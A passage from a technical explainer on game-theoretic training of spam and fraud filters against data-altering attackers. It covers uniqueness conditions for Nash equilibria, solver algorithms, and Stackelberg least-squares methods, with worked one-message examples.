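A regulariser prevents this. With $\rho>0$ the defender can always get an objective value of 1 by choosing $w=0$, so it never chooses a weight above $1/\sqrt\rho$, and a limit on the weight larger than that has no effect. Brückner and colleagues rely on the same fact in their experiments. They restrict weights and features to a ball of arbitrarily large radius so that the theorem applies, and then treat the actions as unrestricted.

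Convex action sets are harder to reconcile with email, because a message either contains a word or does not, while a convex set also includes messages that contain 0.4 of a word. Brückner and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that giving the attacker these extra options makes the defender somewhat more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than a worst-case attacker would make it.

### When it is the only one

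Uniqueness takes three further conditions. Write $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the first and second derivatives of a loss with respect to the score $z$.

- **Equal curvature.** At every score that can occur, and for both labels, $\ell_d''(z,y)=\ell_a''(z,y)$.
- **Enough regularisation.** The two regularisation parameters satisfy

$$\rho_d\,\rho_a>\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_d\lambda_a}\sum_{i=1}^n c_{d,i}\,c_{a,i},\qquad \tau=\sup\tfrac12\big|\ell_d'(z,y)+\ell_a'(z,y)\big| .$$

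- **Separate changes.** Either both players give each message the same weight ($c_{d,i}=c_{a,i}$), or the marginal penalty for changing one message does not depend on what the attacker does to the others.

Here $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_a$ are the smallest curvatures of the regularisers $\Omega_d$ and $\Omega_a$, and the supremum in $\tau$ is over all scores and labels that can occur. If these conditions and those for existence hold, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

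The proof begins by splitting the attacker into $n$ players. Each controls one message and has the same cost function as the original attacker. Because that function is convex and the messages can vary independently, this game with $n+1$ players has the same equilibria as the original.

The next step collects every player's slope in one long vector, which the mathematician Rosen called a pseudo-gradient in 1965:

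$$g(w,x')=\big(r_0\nabla_w\theta_d,\; r_1\nabla_{x_1'}\theta_a,\;\dots,\;r_n\nabla_{x_n'}\theta_a\big).$$

Each block of this vector is the slope of one player's cost with respect to that player's own action, whereas an ordinary gradient contains the slopes of a single function. The numbers $r_i$ can take any positive values, and Brückner and colleagues set $r_0=1$ and $r_i=c_{d,i}/c_{a,i}$.

Rosen showed that the equilibrium is unique if the pseudo-gradient $g$ is strictly monotone, meaning that $(g(u)-g(v))^\top(u-v)>0$ for any two different combinations $u$ and $v$ of the players' actions. If both $u$ and $v$ were equilibria, no player could lower its cost at $u$ by moving towards its action in $v$, so $g(u)^\top(v-u)\ge0$. By the same reasoning, $g(v)^\top(u-v)\ge0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g(u)-g(v))^\top(u-v)\le0$, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

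It remains to check monotonicity, and for this it is enough that the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $g$ is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top Jv>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. Brückner and colleagues write $J$ as a sum of three matrices:

- A matrix containing the curvatures of the losses. If the weights change in direction $v_0$ and message $i$ in direction $v_i$, it contributes $\sum_i c_{d,i}\,\ell_i''\,(v_0^\top x_i'+v_i^\top w)^2$, where $\ell_i''$ is the shared curvature at message $i$. This sum is never negative. It takes this form only because the two losses have equal curvature and the $r_i$ cancel the difference in weights.
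- A matrix containing the slopes of the losses, with the guaranteed minimum curvature of the regularisers on its diagonal. The bound on $\rho_d\rho_a$ makes it positive definite.
- A matrix containing whatever curvature the regularisers have beyond that minimum. Separate changes, or equal weights, ensure that its contribution is never negative.

A sum of this kind is positive definite, which completes the proof.

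The matrix of loss curvatures cannot guarantee a unique equilibrium on its own. The expression in brackets is the change in message $i$'s score, and it is zero if the weights shrink while the features grow in proportion. The losses do not curve in that direction, so uniqueness has to come from the regularisers. The two equilibria at $\gamma=6.25$ differ in this way, since one has four times the weight and a quarter of the feature value of the other, which gives the same score.

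### The bound in the one-message game

With one message the whole calculation fits on a line. Differentiating the two slopes gives

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2x'^2+2\rho & 4wx'-2\\ 4wx' & 2w^2+2\gamma\end{pmatrix}
=2\begin{pmatrix}x'^2 & wx'\\ wx' & w^2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\rho & 2wx'-2\\ 2wx' & 2\gamma\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix of leftover curvature is zero here, since both penalties are exact squares. The loss-curvature matrix contributes $2(v_0x'+v_1w)^2\ge0$. The other is positive definite when $4\rho\gamma>(2wx'-1)^2$. If the weight and the feature both lie between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 1, and the condition becomes

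$$\rho\gamma>\tfrac14 .$$

The general formula gives the same result with $\lambda_d=\lambda_a=2$ and $\tau=1$. The game with $\rho=\gamma=1$ satisfies it comfortably.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary, since the equilibrium in this box is unique for all positive $\rho$ and $\gamma$. At an equilibrium, the attacker's response and the defender's retraining together multiply a small change in the weight by $2(1-x')(2wx'-1)$. If there were two equilibria, this factor would be at least 1 at one of them, but it stays below 1 inside the box.

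The bound rises in a larger box because a squared loss becomes steeper without limit as the score moves away from its target. If the weight can reach 5, the largest value of $(2wx'-1)^2$ is 81, and the guarantee requires $\rho\gamma>20.25$. A loss with bounded slope gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the box, which is one advantage of the logistic loss.

### The flaw in the 2009 theorem

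An earlier version of the theorem appeared in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009), which stated conditions for a unique equilibrium and gave algorithms for finding it. According to the preprint by Brückner and colleagues, Christian Kanzow found a mistake in the proof in 2010. He then helped write the corrected version.

The 2009 proof also split the matrix $J$ into parts, in that case two. It showed that all eigenvalues of each part have a positive real part, and concluded that the same holds for the sum. For matrices that are not symmetric this can fail. Take

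$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+B=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 1, as are both eigenvalues of $B$, but the eigenvalues of $A+B$ are 6 and $-2$.

Another gap was that the sum might not be positive definite even if all its eigenvalues were positive, because $J$ is not symmetric in general. The matrix $A$ is an example of this too, since $v^\top Av=-2$ for $v=(1,-1)$. The corrected proof works from the start with definiteness, which does carry over to sums.

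### What the conditions require in practice

Equal curvature, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction, is the most limiting of the conditions. Two functions with the same second derivative differ only by a straight line, so the attacker's loss must equal the defender's loss plus a constant and a multiple of the score $z$. The logistic loss meets this condition. On spam, the attacker's loss is $\log(1+e^{z})$, which equals the defender's loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, plus $z$. On honest mail, the two losses are identical. The loss of a saboteur who wants every decision to be wrong, $\ell(-z,y)$, also meets the condition.

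Many plausible attackers do not meet the theorem's conditions. For example, the theorem does not apply if a spammer's loss levels off once a message is certain to be blocked, while the defender's loss has a different shape. It also doesn't cover the zero-sum game with a logistic loss, because the attacker's loss would then be the negative of the defender's, which curves downwards. The players can still have different interests, because the defender chooses its own weights $c_{d,i}$ and the attacker chooses $c_{a,i}$. But these weights are fixed, so they cannot reflect a change in what each payment is worth, such as when a card fraudster splits one large payment into several small ones.

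Under the bound on $\rho_d\rho_a$, the regularisation the defender needs depends on the attacker's. When the attacker can rewrite data easily, $\rho_a$ is small, so the defender has to penalise large weights heavily for the guarantee to hold. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, because a weakly regularised filter would do badly anyway if the training data resembled the future data so little. This is reasonable, but the value of $\rho_d$ that gives the most accurate filter may not satisfy the bound.

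The remaining conditions usually hold. Standard regularisers are smooth and strongly convex, and squared distance is computed for each message separately. A penalty that was smaller when many messages were given the same new wording, as with a template, might not separate by message. The theorem would then apply only if both players weighted the messages identically.

### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

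Brückner and colleagues use the theorem to build two practical methods. Both keep the squared-distance transformation cost, the penalty on large weights and the attacker's loss $\ell(z,-1)$.

Nash logistic regression uses the logistic loss for both players. Its slope never exceeds 1 in size, so $\tau<1$. The regularisers have minimum curvatures $\lambda_d=1$ and $\lambda_a=1/n$, and the condition for a unique equilibrium becomes

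$$\rho_d\,\rho_a\;\ge\;n\sum_{i=1}^n c_{d,i}\,c_{a,i}.$$

If either player weights all messages equally, each of that player's $c$ values is $1/n$ and the right-hand side is 1, whatever the other player's weights are. It rises above 1 when both players give the most weight to the same messages. With 200 spam and 200 honest messages, if both players count an honest message ten times as much as a spam message, it is about 1.67.

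Much of the bound comes from honest mail. Half the sum of the two losses' slopes stays below $\tfrac12$ on a spam message, where the slopes partly cancel, but can come close to 1 on an honest message, where they add up. The theorem uses the larger figure for every message. In a sample of equally weighted messages, half of them spam, the same proof would work with $\rho_d\rho_a\ge0.625$.

The Nash support vector machine addresses a practical drawback of the logistic loss, which is never exactly zero, so that every training message influences the final weights. An ordinary support vector machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yz)$, and ignores messages that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. But the hinge loss has a corner and no second derivative there. Brückner and colleagues therefore design a trigonometric loss with a smoothness setting $s>0$:

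$$\ell(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz & \text{if } yz<-s,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}\,yz\Big) & \text{if } |yz|\le s,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } yz>s.\end{cases}$$

The trigonometric loss is zero for messages well on the right side of the boundary, grows linearly for messages well on the wrong side, and joins the two with a piece of cosine. The condition for uniqueness is the same as for Nash logistic regression, except that the inequality is strict because the slope of the trigonometric loss reaches 1, while the logistic slope only approaches it. With equal weights, the product must therefore exceed 1.

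Both methods also work with kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two messages are without listing their features. The defender's weights and the attacker's altered messages then have to be combinations of the training messages. The defender chooses $n$ coefficients and the attacker chooses an $n\times n$ matrix. If that matrix is the identity, the messages are unchanged and the defender faces an ordinary training problem. A real attacker would still have to find an email that corresponds to its chosen combination. Brückner and colleagues note that this problem usually has more than one solution, and that each player's loss is the same for all of them.

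### Why plain retraining is not enough

Repeated retraining found the equilibrium of the one-message game at $\rho=\gamma=1$, but it can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose the penalty for rewriting is very small, with $\gamma=0.01$ and $\rho=1$. The only equilibrium has a weight of about 0.197. If the defender starts at 0.5, the attacker pushes the feature almost to zero, and retraining cuts the weight to 0.038. The attacker then stops rewriting, and the next filter has a weight of 0.495. The weight continues to alternate between roughly 0.495 and 0.039 forever, a pattern much like that of the word-adding spammers in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues.

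The players fail to reach the equilibrium because each moves all the way to its best response. If both move only halfway each time, starting from $w=0.5$ and the original message, they spiral in to the equilibrium. No theorem guarantees this convergence, since the product $\rho\gamma$ is 0.01 here, far below the bound of $\tfrac14$. Both algorithms of Brückner and colleagues set the length of each step automatically and are guaranteed to converge when their conditions hold.

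### Line search on the Nikaido-Isoda function

One algorithm turns the search for an equilibrium into a minimisation problem. For the current pair $(w,x')$ and a proposed alternative $(\hat w,\hat x)$, the Nikaido-Isoda function adds up what each player would save by switching alone:

$$\vartheta=r_0\big[\theta_d(w,x')-\theta_d(\hat w,x')\big]+\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\big[\theta_a(w,x')-\theta_a(w,x'_{(i)})\big],$$

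where $x'_{(i)}$ is $x'$ with only message $i$ replaced by its proposed version. Let $\bar\vartheta(w,x')$ be the largest possible value of this sum over all alternatives. It is never negative, because every player can stay where it is and save nothing. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

The algorithm brings $\bar\vartheta$ down to zero as follows:

1. Start from any weights and the unaltered messages.
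2. Compute both players' best responses to the current pair.
3. Try moving both players all the way to these best responses. If $\bar\vartheta$ does not fall by enough, try a fifth of the distance, then a twenty-fifth, and so on.
4. Accept the longest step that works, and repeat from step 2 until the pair hardly moves.

When the conditions for uniqueness hold, the direction toward the best responses is always a descent direction for $\bar\vartheta$, so some step length will work. Brückner and colleagues used a factor of one fifth and counted a run as failed after shortening the step 30 times.

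In the one-message game with $\rho=\gamma=1$, starting from $w=0.5$ and $x'=1$, the defender is at its best response and the attacker could lower its objective by 0.05. A full step moves the attacker to $x'=0.8$ and reduces the players' total possible improvement from 0.05 to about 0.0002.

Each of these evaluations takes a lot of computation in a real game. The defender's best response to a set of altered messages is an ordinary trained filter, so every trial step includes a complete training run.

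### The extragradient method

The other algorithm avoids these inner training runs by using the slopes directly. At an equilibrium $u^*$, no permitted change in any player's action lowers that player's cost, at least for small changes. In terms of the pseudo-gradient,

$$g(u^*)^\top(u-u^*)\ge0\qquad\text{for every permitted } u .$$

Mathematicians call this a variational inequality. Because every player's cost is convex in its own action, its solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

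Repeatedly moving each player a small step down the gradient of its own objective can fail to find an equilibrium, because each gradient treats the other players' choices as fixed. Suppose one player chooses $w$ to minimise $wx'$ and the other chooses $x'$ to minimise $-wx'$, so that the only equilibrium is at $(0,0)$. From $(1,0)$, a step of length 0.1 leads to $(1,\,0.1)$, which is further from the equilibrium, and later steps spiral outwards.

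The extragradient method looks ahead first. It computes the slopes at the trial point $(1,\,0.1)$ and then uses them to take a step from the original point, $(1,0)$. This leads to $(0.99,\,0.1)$, slightly closer to the equilibrium. In the version of Brückner and colleagues each iteration has four steps:

1. Move all players down their slopes from the current point. If this takes any of them outside its permitted set, bring it back to the nearest permitted action. (For a ball, this only means shortening the vector.)
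2. Shorten this trial move until the slopes at its end still point clearly in the same direction.
3. Compute the pseudo-gradient there, and from it the length of the real step.
4. Go back to the starting point, take the real step with the new slopes, and again correct any action that has left its permitted set.

No step requires training a filter, but the method often needs several thousand iterations.

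### Restarts and run times

Brückner and colleagues tested how much the bound matters. They drew 400 emails from an email provider's collection and ran the extragradient method and then the line search on them, each from a different random starting point. If both methods find the same filter, the distance between their weight vectors should shrink to zero. They did this ten times for each of several settings, with equal weights, so that the bound was $\rho_d\rho_a\ge1$.

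When the product of the parameters was 2 or 1, the two methods always agreed to within numerical accuracy. They still agreed when the product was too small by a factor of 2 or 4. At larger factors, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these larger factors as 8 and 16, but its graph's legend shows 16 and 64, so it is unclear exactly where the problems start. The equilibrium filter always differed from ordinary logistic regression trained on the same emails.

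Agreement between restarts suggests that the equilibrium is unique but doesn't prove it. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that, below the bound, either the equilibrium is still unique or the algorithms are unlikely to find another. The one-message game with $\rho=0$ and $\gamma=6.25$ shows how the second case can arise. Retraining from any weight between 0 and 5 leads to the equilibrium at 1.25, so even a hundred starting points in that range would not reveal the one at 5. The theorem shows only that the bounds are sufficient for a unique equilibrium, although Brückner at one point calls them "necessary".

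Both the line search and the extragradient method were much slower than ordinary training when Brückner and colleagues timed them on training sets of 50 to 3,200 emails. The line search usually needed only a few iterations, but took up to 150 times as long as the corresponding ordinary method. The results did not show clearly which of the two algorithms was faster.

The size of the attacker's action explains part of this. In these experiments each message had as many features as there were training messages, so with 400 emails the defender chose 400 numbers and the attacker chose 160,000. With 3,200 emails the attacker chose more than ten million. The squared-distance penalty allows a shortcut in the line search, because the attacker's best response moves each message along $w$ and only one number per message, the distance, has to be found. The defender would still have to train repeatedly.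 The extra time also improved accuracy most on small and medium-sized training sets, where an ordinary filter trains quickly anyway.

### Later solvers

Großhans and Scheffer (2015), in *Solving Prediction Games with Parallel Batch Gradient Descent*, aim to reduce the run time by dividing the work among processors. Each processor runs gradient descent on its own batches of data, and a single final step combines the results, so the processors spend little time waiting for one another. This makes larger games more practical on a cluster of machines, though dividing the work does not in itself reduce the total amount of computation.

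Some newer solvers do not depend on the structure of a prediction game. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, minimise exploitability, a measure of how much players could gain by deviating. When every $r_i$ is 1, $\bar\vartheta$ measures the sum of these gains over the players. Computing exact best responses takes the most computation, so they approximate them. One version trains a function to predict each player's best response while the players' strategies are still changing. The other keeps a collection of candidate responses for each player and uses whichever performs best. They report better results than earlier methods on a range of continuous games and on training generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to detect them.

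A solver of this kind could replace the line search in a prediction game when the losses have different curvatures and the theorem no longer applies. The defender could then no longer be sure that the equilibrium is the only one. Low exploitability means that no player could gain much by changing only their own action, but a second pair of actions may have the same property, and the attacker might be choosing its action from that pair.

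## Computing a Stackelberg equilibrium when the attacker sees the model

When the attacker can read the filter, the defender has to work out how the attacker would respond to each candidate filter before calculating the loss from using it. In the one-message game, a short formula gave the attacker's response, but most games have no such formula.

### The bilevel program and tied best responses

Write $R(w)$ for the set of the attacker's best responses to the weights $w$. The defender solves

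$$\min_w\ \max_{D'\in R(w)}\theta_d(w,D'),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{D'}\theta_a(w,D').$$

This is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem among its constraints. Such programs are NP-hard in general, so researchers look for special cases they can solve.

The maximum matters only when the attacker has several best responses. It makes the program pessimistic, because the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that hurts the defender most. Replacing the maximum with a minimum makes the program optimistic, because the defender then assumes the attacker will choose the one that is best for the defender. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) describes both versions, then considers only games in which the attacker always has a single best response.

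Suppose a bank can check a share $w$ of card payments and a share $1-w$ of transfers. A fraudster earns the same from either kind of fraud if the bank misses it, but a missed card fraud costs the bank 4 and a missed transfer fraud costs it 1. At $w=\tfrac12$ the fraudster is indifferent. An optimistic bank assumes the fraudster will then pick transfers, so it chooses $\tfrac12$ and expects to lose 0.5. If the fraudster picks cards instead, the bank loses 2. A pessimistic bank sets $w$ slightly above $\tfrac12$, so that the fraudster strictly prefers transfers, and loses slightly more than 0.5. It can bring this loss as close to 0.5 as it likes but never reach it, so the pessimistic program has no exact solution here.

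### Reducing each message to one unknown

Standard solvers replace the attacker's problem with its first-order conditions. Brückner and Scheffer warn that these solvers suit only small problems and may not converge even to a local optimum. The main obstacle is limits on the inputs the attacker may choose. When the best response reaches a limit, it can change direction abruptly as $w$ changes, and the derivatives a solver needs do not exist at that point.

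Theorem 1 of Brückner and Scheffer avoids this by removing the limits. It assumes that the attacker pays the squared distance, that its loss is convex with a continuous derivative, and that every point in the feature space corresponds to some possible message. For fixed $w$, the attacker's cost then splits into a separate problem for each message:

$$\min_{x_i'}\; c_{a,i}\,\ell_a(w^\top x_i',y_i)+\frac{\rho_a}{2n}\|x_i'-x_i\|^2 .$$

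Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$c_{a,i}\,\ell_a'(w^\top x_i',y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_a}{n}(x_i'-x_i)=0 .$$

The first term is a multiple of $w$, so the change $x_i'-x_i$ must be one too. (A sideways move, at right angles to $w$, would add to the transformation cost without changing the score.) Writing $x_i'=x_i+\tau_i w$ makes the new score $w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2$, and the condition becomes one equation in one unknown:

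$$\tau_i=-\frac{n}{\rho_a}\,c_{a,i}\,\ell_a'\big(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\;y_i\big).$$

As $\tau_i$ increases, the left side rises and the right side stays constant or falls, because the slope of a convex loss never decreases, so the equation has exactly one solution. Emails with the same features as the best response get the same score, so the optimistic and pessimistic programs coincide.

The defender's problem is now

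$$\min_{w,\tau}\;\sum_{i=1}^n c_{d,i}\,\ell_d\big(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\;y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_d}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

subject to the $n$ equations for $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$. The attacker's part now has only one unknown per message. Like the convex action sets in the Nash theorem, the unrestricted feature space may prepare the defender for messages that nobody can send.

### Three losses for the attacker

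**Worst-case loss.** Here the attacker's loss is $-\ell_d$. Unless $\ell_d$ is a straight line, $\ell_d$ and $-\ell_d$ cannot both be convex, so Theorem 1 does not apply. Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how far each message can move. If the defender uses the hinge loss, this gives the support vector machine (SVM) for invariances, an existing method that trains on the worst permitted version of every example. For a linear filter and a maximum distance $r$, that version has loss $\max(0,\,1-y_iw^\top x_i+r\|w\|)$, which is convex in $w$, so any local solution is global.

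A limit on how far the attacker can move the data is equivalent to a penalty on moving it, as Brückner and Scheffer say, but only for one filter at a time. Under a penalty, the attacker moves the data further when the filter has larger weights, whereas a fixed limit is the same for every filter.

**Linear loss.** With $\ell_a(z,y)=z$, the attacker wants every score to be low and values each unit of reduction equally. The loss has slope 1 everywhere, so $\tau_i=-k_i$ with $k_i=n\,c_{a,i}/\rho_a$, and the attack lowers each score by $k_i\|w\|^2$. To avoid a hinge loss, the defender must give spam an original score of at least $1+k_i\|w\|^2$, while honest mail only has to score below $-(1-k_i\|w\|^2)$. With $k_i=\tfrac14$ and $\|w\|=1$, the two thresholds are 1.25 and $-0.75$. This is the SVM with uneven margins, which other researchers had proposed for sorting documents. As $\rho_a$ grows,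 the margins even out and it becomes an ordinary SVM.

A strong enough regulariser makes this problem convex. Only the honest messages curve the wrong way, and the loss on each of them is

$$\max\big(0,\;1+w^\top x_i-k_i\|w\|^2\big)=\max\big(k_i\|w\|^2,\;1+w^\top x_i\big)-k_i\|w\|^2,$$

a convex function minus $k_i\|w\|^2$. The defender's regulariser cancels the subtracted terms if $\rho_d/2$ is at least the sum of $c_{d,i}k_i$ over the honest messages. With equal weights and half the mail honest, this means $\rho_d\rho_a\ge1$, the same bound that guaranteed a unique Nash equilibrium for the logistic loss.

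**Logistic loss.** With $\ell_a(z,y)=\log(1+e^z)$, the attacker gains little by lowering a score that is already low. The equation for $\tau_i$ becomes

$$\tau_i\big(1+e^{-w^\top x_i-\tau_i\|w\|^2}\big)+k_i=0 .$$

With $k_i=1$ and $\|w\|=1$, a message with a score of 1 moves down to about 0.40, but a message at $-3$ moves only to $-3.05$. Honest mail mostly has low scores already, so it stays nearly unchanged even without a rule that forbids honest senders from adapting.

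Brückner and Scheffer propose solving this version by sequential quadratic programming. At each step the solver approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, then moves towards the solution of this approximate problem. If the losses are smooth enough, the method reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions. That point may not give the best filter, and may not even be a local minimum.

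### Least squares and a guaranteed global optimum

Squared losses allow a much stronger guarantee. Suppose each input has a true label $y_i$ and a label $t_i$ that the attacker wants the model to predict. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, give the example of policyholders who edit what they report about themselves to lower their health insurance premiums. The attacker minimises $(w^\top x_i'-t_i)^2+\gamma\|x_i'-x_i\|^2$. Again it moves along $w$, and its best response changes the prediction to

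$$\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha t_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

The prediction after the attack is a weighted average of the original prediction and the attacker's target, and larger model weights $w$ move it closer to the target. The defender minimises the squared differences between these averages and the true labels, an objective that is not convex in $w$.

The one-message game without the defender's regulariser is an example, with $t=0$ and $y=1$. At $\gamma=1$ the score is $w/(1+w^2)$, which peaks at $\tfrac12$ when $w=1$, giving the defender a loss of $\tfrac14$. The simultaneous version had no equilibrium because the defender always wanted a larger weight. A defender who moves first stops at $w=1$ because it anticipates that a larger weight would make the attacker rewrite the message enough to lower the score.

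**Bisection.** The first global method came from Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, describe how it works. The method guesses a cost $q$, checks whether any filter achieves it, and halves the range of possible values after each check. Multiplying out the denominator turns the check into the problem

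$$F(q)=\min_{w,\alpha}\;\big\|\alpha t+Xw-(1+\alpha)y\big\|^2-q(1+\alpha)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. The lowest achievable cost is the value at which $F(q)=0$.

The problem inside each check is also non-convex, but it involves only two quadratic functions, so a theorem called the S-lemma applies. Under mild conditions, if one quadratic function is never negative where another is zero, then adding some multiple of the second to the first gives a function that is non-negative everywhere. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so each check becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem with this kind of matrix constraint.

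Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(2\,y^\top y/\varepsilon)$ checks, which came to about 30 in the 2021 tests. Each step of the solver inside a check takes on the order of $p^3$ operations for $p$ features. The proof assumes that every check is exact, but no numerical solver is exact.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues showed that the halving is unnecessary. They treat the loss as an unknown and find the largest value that no filter can get below. Using the S-lemma, they write this problem as one semidefinite program, almost the same size as each of Bishop's. They then compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one matrix with $p+1$ rows to reduce it to a second-order cone program, a simpler kind of convex problem in which each solver step takes a number of operations proportional to $p$.

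On artificial data with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. The headline speed-up of more than 20,000 times leaves out the 0.41 seconds needed to compute the eigenvalues for the cone program. With that time included, the speed-up is still nearly 10,000 times. At 6,000 features, the eigenvalues take about 10 seconds and the cone program about 3.

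The global solution also predicted better. On 1,599 red wines, whose producer wanted to raise low quality scores, the exact methods had a lower average error than both ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the weights) and Brückner and Scheffer's general formulation, which guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions. On 52,397 blog posts with 281 features, the cone program took about a thousandth as long as bisection.

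**The sphere.** The 2022 method of Wang and colleagues needs neither conic programs nor eigenvalues. It replaces $w$ and $\alpha$ by

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Because $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$, these satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, and the fraction disappears from the defender's cost:

$$\Big\|\tfrac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w+\tfrac{\tilde\alpha}{2}t-\big(y-\tfrac t2\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

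This is ordinary least squares, except that the unknowns must lie on a sphere of radius 1. The point $\tilde\alpha=1$ corresponds to infinite weights, so Wang and colleagues must assume that some finite filter is optimal. In the one-message game at $\gamma=1$, the sphere is a circle and the objective is $(\tilde w/2-1)^2$. The best point on the circle is $\tilde w=1$, $\tilde\alpha=0$, which converts back to $w=1$.

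Researchers in optimisation had already developed fast methods for such problems. Wang and colleagues show that finding a solution within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $N/\sqrt\varepsilon$ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of nonzero entries in the data. The solvers they use in practice multiply the data matrix by vectors, which is fast when most entries are zero, as in word counts.

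**Alternating steps.** Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the spherical problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers. They keep two copies of the unknowns, $r$ and $s$, and a record $v$ of the disagreement between them, and they repeat three steps:

1. Choose $r$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on its distance from $s+v$. This means solving a system of linear equations.
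2. Rescale $r-v$ to length 1 and call the result $s$.
3. Add $s-r$ to $v$.

The linear system has the same matrix at every step, so the solver factorises it once. For dense data the factorisation takes about $p^3/3$ operations, and each later step takes on the order of $p^2$.

These steps can converge to a point that is not globally optimal. Wei and colleagues argue otherwise, because any point the steps converge to satisfies the first-order conditions. But on the circle of the one-message game, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ both satisfy those conditions, and $(-1,0)$ means $w=-1$, which has the highest cost of any weight, 2.25. The algorithm converges to $(-1,0)$ if $s$ starts exactly there, with $v=0$ and a penalty constant of 10. If $s$ starts slightly to one side, it moves away, so the flaw may seldom matter in practice. On three real data sets, the algorithm's costs matched those of the cone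 program to within one part in ten thousand.

A defender can check whether a given point $r$ is globally optimal by writing the loss as $r^\top Hr+2g^\top r$ plus a constant and finding the number $\lambda$ for which $(H+\lambda I)r=-g$. The point is globally optimal exactly when $H+\lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalue. In the example, the best point has $\lambda=\tfrac14$ and passes this test, while the worst has $\lambda=-\tfrac34$ and fails.

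Wei and colleagues timed their method on a laptop against the cone program and a Lanczos solver, which needs only matrix-vector products. On very sparse artificial data with 15,000 inputs and 30,000 features, their method took 0.68 seconds, the Lanczos solver 1.35 and the cone program 342. With 90,000 inputs, the Lanczos solver was faster than their method, at 2.78 seconds against 8.97. It was also faster on dense data with 5,000 inputs and 10,000 features, at 4.9 seconds against 12.5. Their 2026 algorithm is therefore an improvement mainly for sparse data with no more inputs than features.

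All of these methods solve a narrower game than Brückner and Scheffer's. The defender has no regulariser, and adding one would make the spherical problem non-quadratic, because $\|w\|^2$ becomes $\gamma(1+\tilde\alpha)/(1-\tilde\alpha)$. The attacker must also weight every input equally, since otherwise each input would have its own $\alpha$. The defender's weights can differ, because they only rescale the rows of the data.

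### Gradient methods for larger games

In 2019, before these exact methods, Naveiro and Ríos Insua proposed a more general method that also covers models such as neural networks. The defender simulates the attacker by taking $T$ small steps down the slope of the attacker's cost, and treats the result as the attacker's best response. The defender's own cost can then be calculated from $w$ through a long series of ordinary operations, so the chain rule gives its slope with respect to $w$. The defender moves $w$ a small step downhill and simulates the attacker again.

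There are two ways to compute the slope. The backward method works from the final cost back through the simulation. It takes about as long as the simulation, however many weights the defender has, but it must store all $T$ intermediate attacks. The forward method updates the derivatives of the attack alongside the attack and stores no history, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of values the attacker controls. Naveiro and Ríos Insua prove that the simulated attack approaches the true best response as $T$ grows, provided that there is only one best response and the attacker's cost slopes down towards it from everywhere. They do not prove that the defender's descent reaches a global optimum.

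They tested the backward method on 4,898 white wines, with a rival producer who alters 11 measurements to lower the predicted quality. The defender chose 11 weights, and the simulated attacker chose 35,893 numbers. Training took 132 seconds on average. (They also report 2.66 seconds per defender step, but at that rate 132 seconds allows about 50 steps, not the 350 they mention.) As the attacks grew stronger, the error of ridge regression rose, while that of the game-trained model stayed almost constant. But the simulation was unnecessary, because both players had squared losses and the attacker's penalty for altering the data was the squared distance, so the weighted-average formula gives the exact attack.

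*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) handles several attackers who also compete with one another, such as sellers of fake reviews for rival restaurants. Its method adds a penalty to the leader's loss based on how much each attacker could reduce its own loss by switching to its best response. This avoids differentiating through the attackers' responses. With $k$ attackers, the method needs on the order of $k^2\varepsilon^{-6}$ slope calculations, or slightly more, to reach a point where the leader's slope is at most $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that bound by at least 64. The proof requires the attackers' game to have a single, stable equilibrium for every choice the leader can make.

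### Pessimistic models with tied responses

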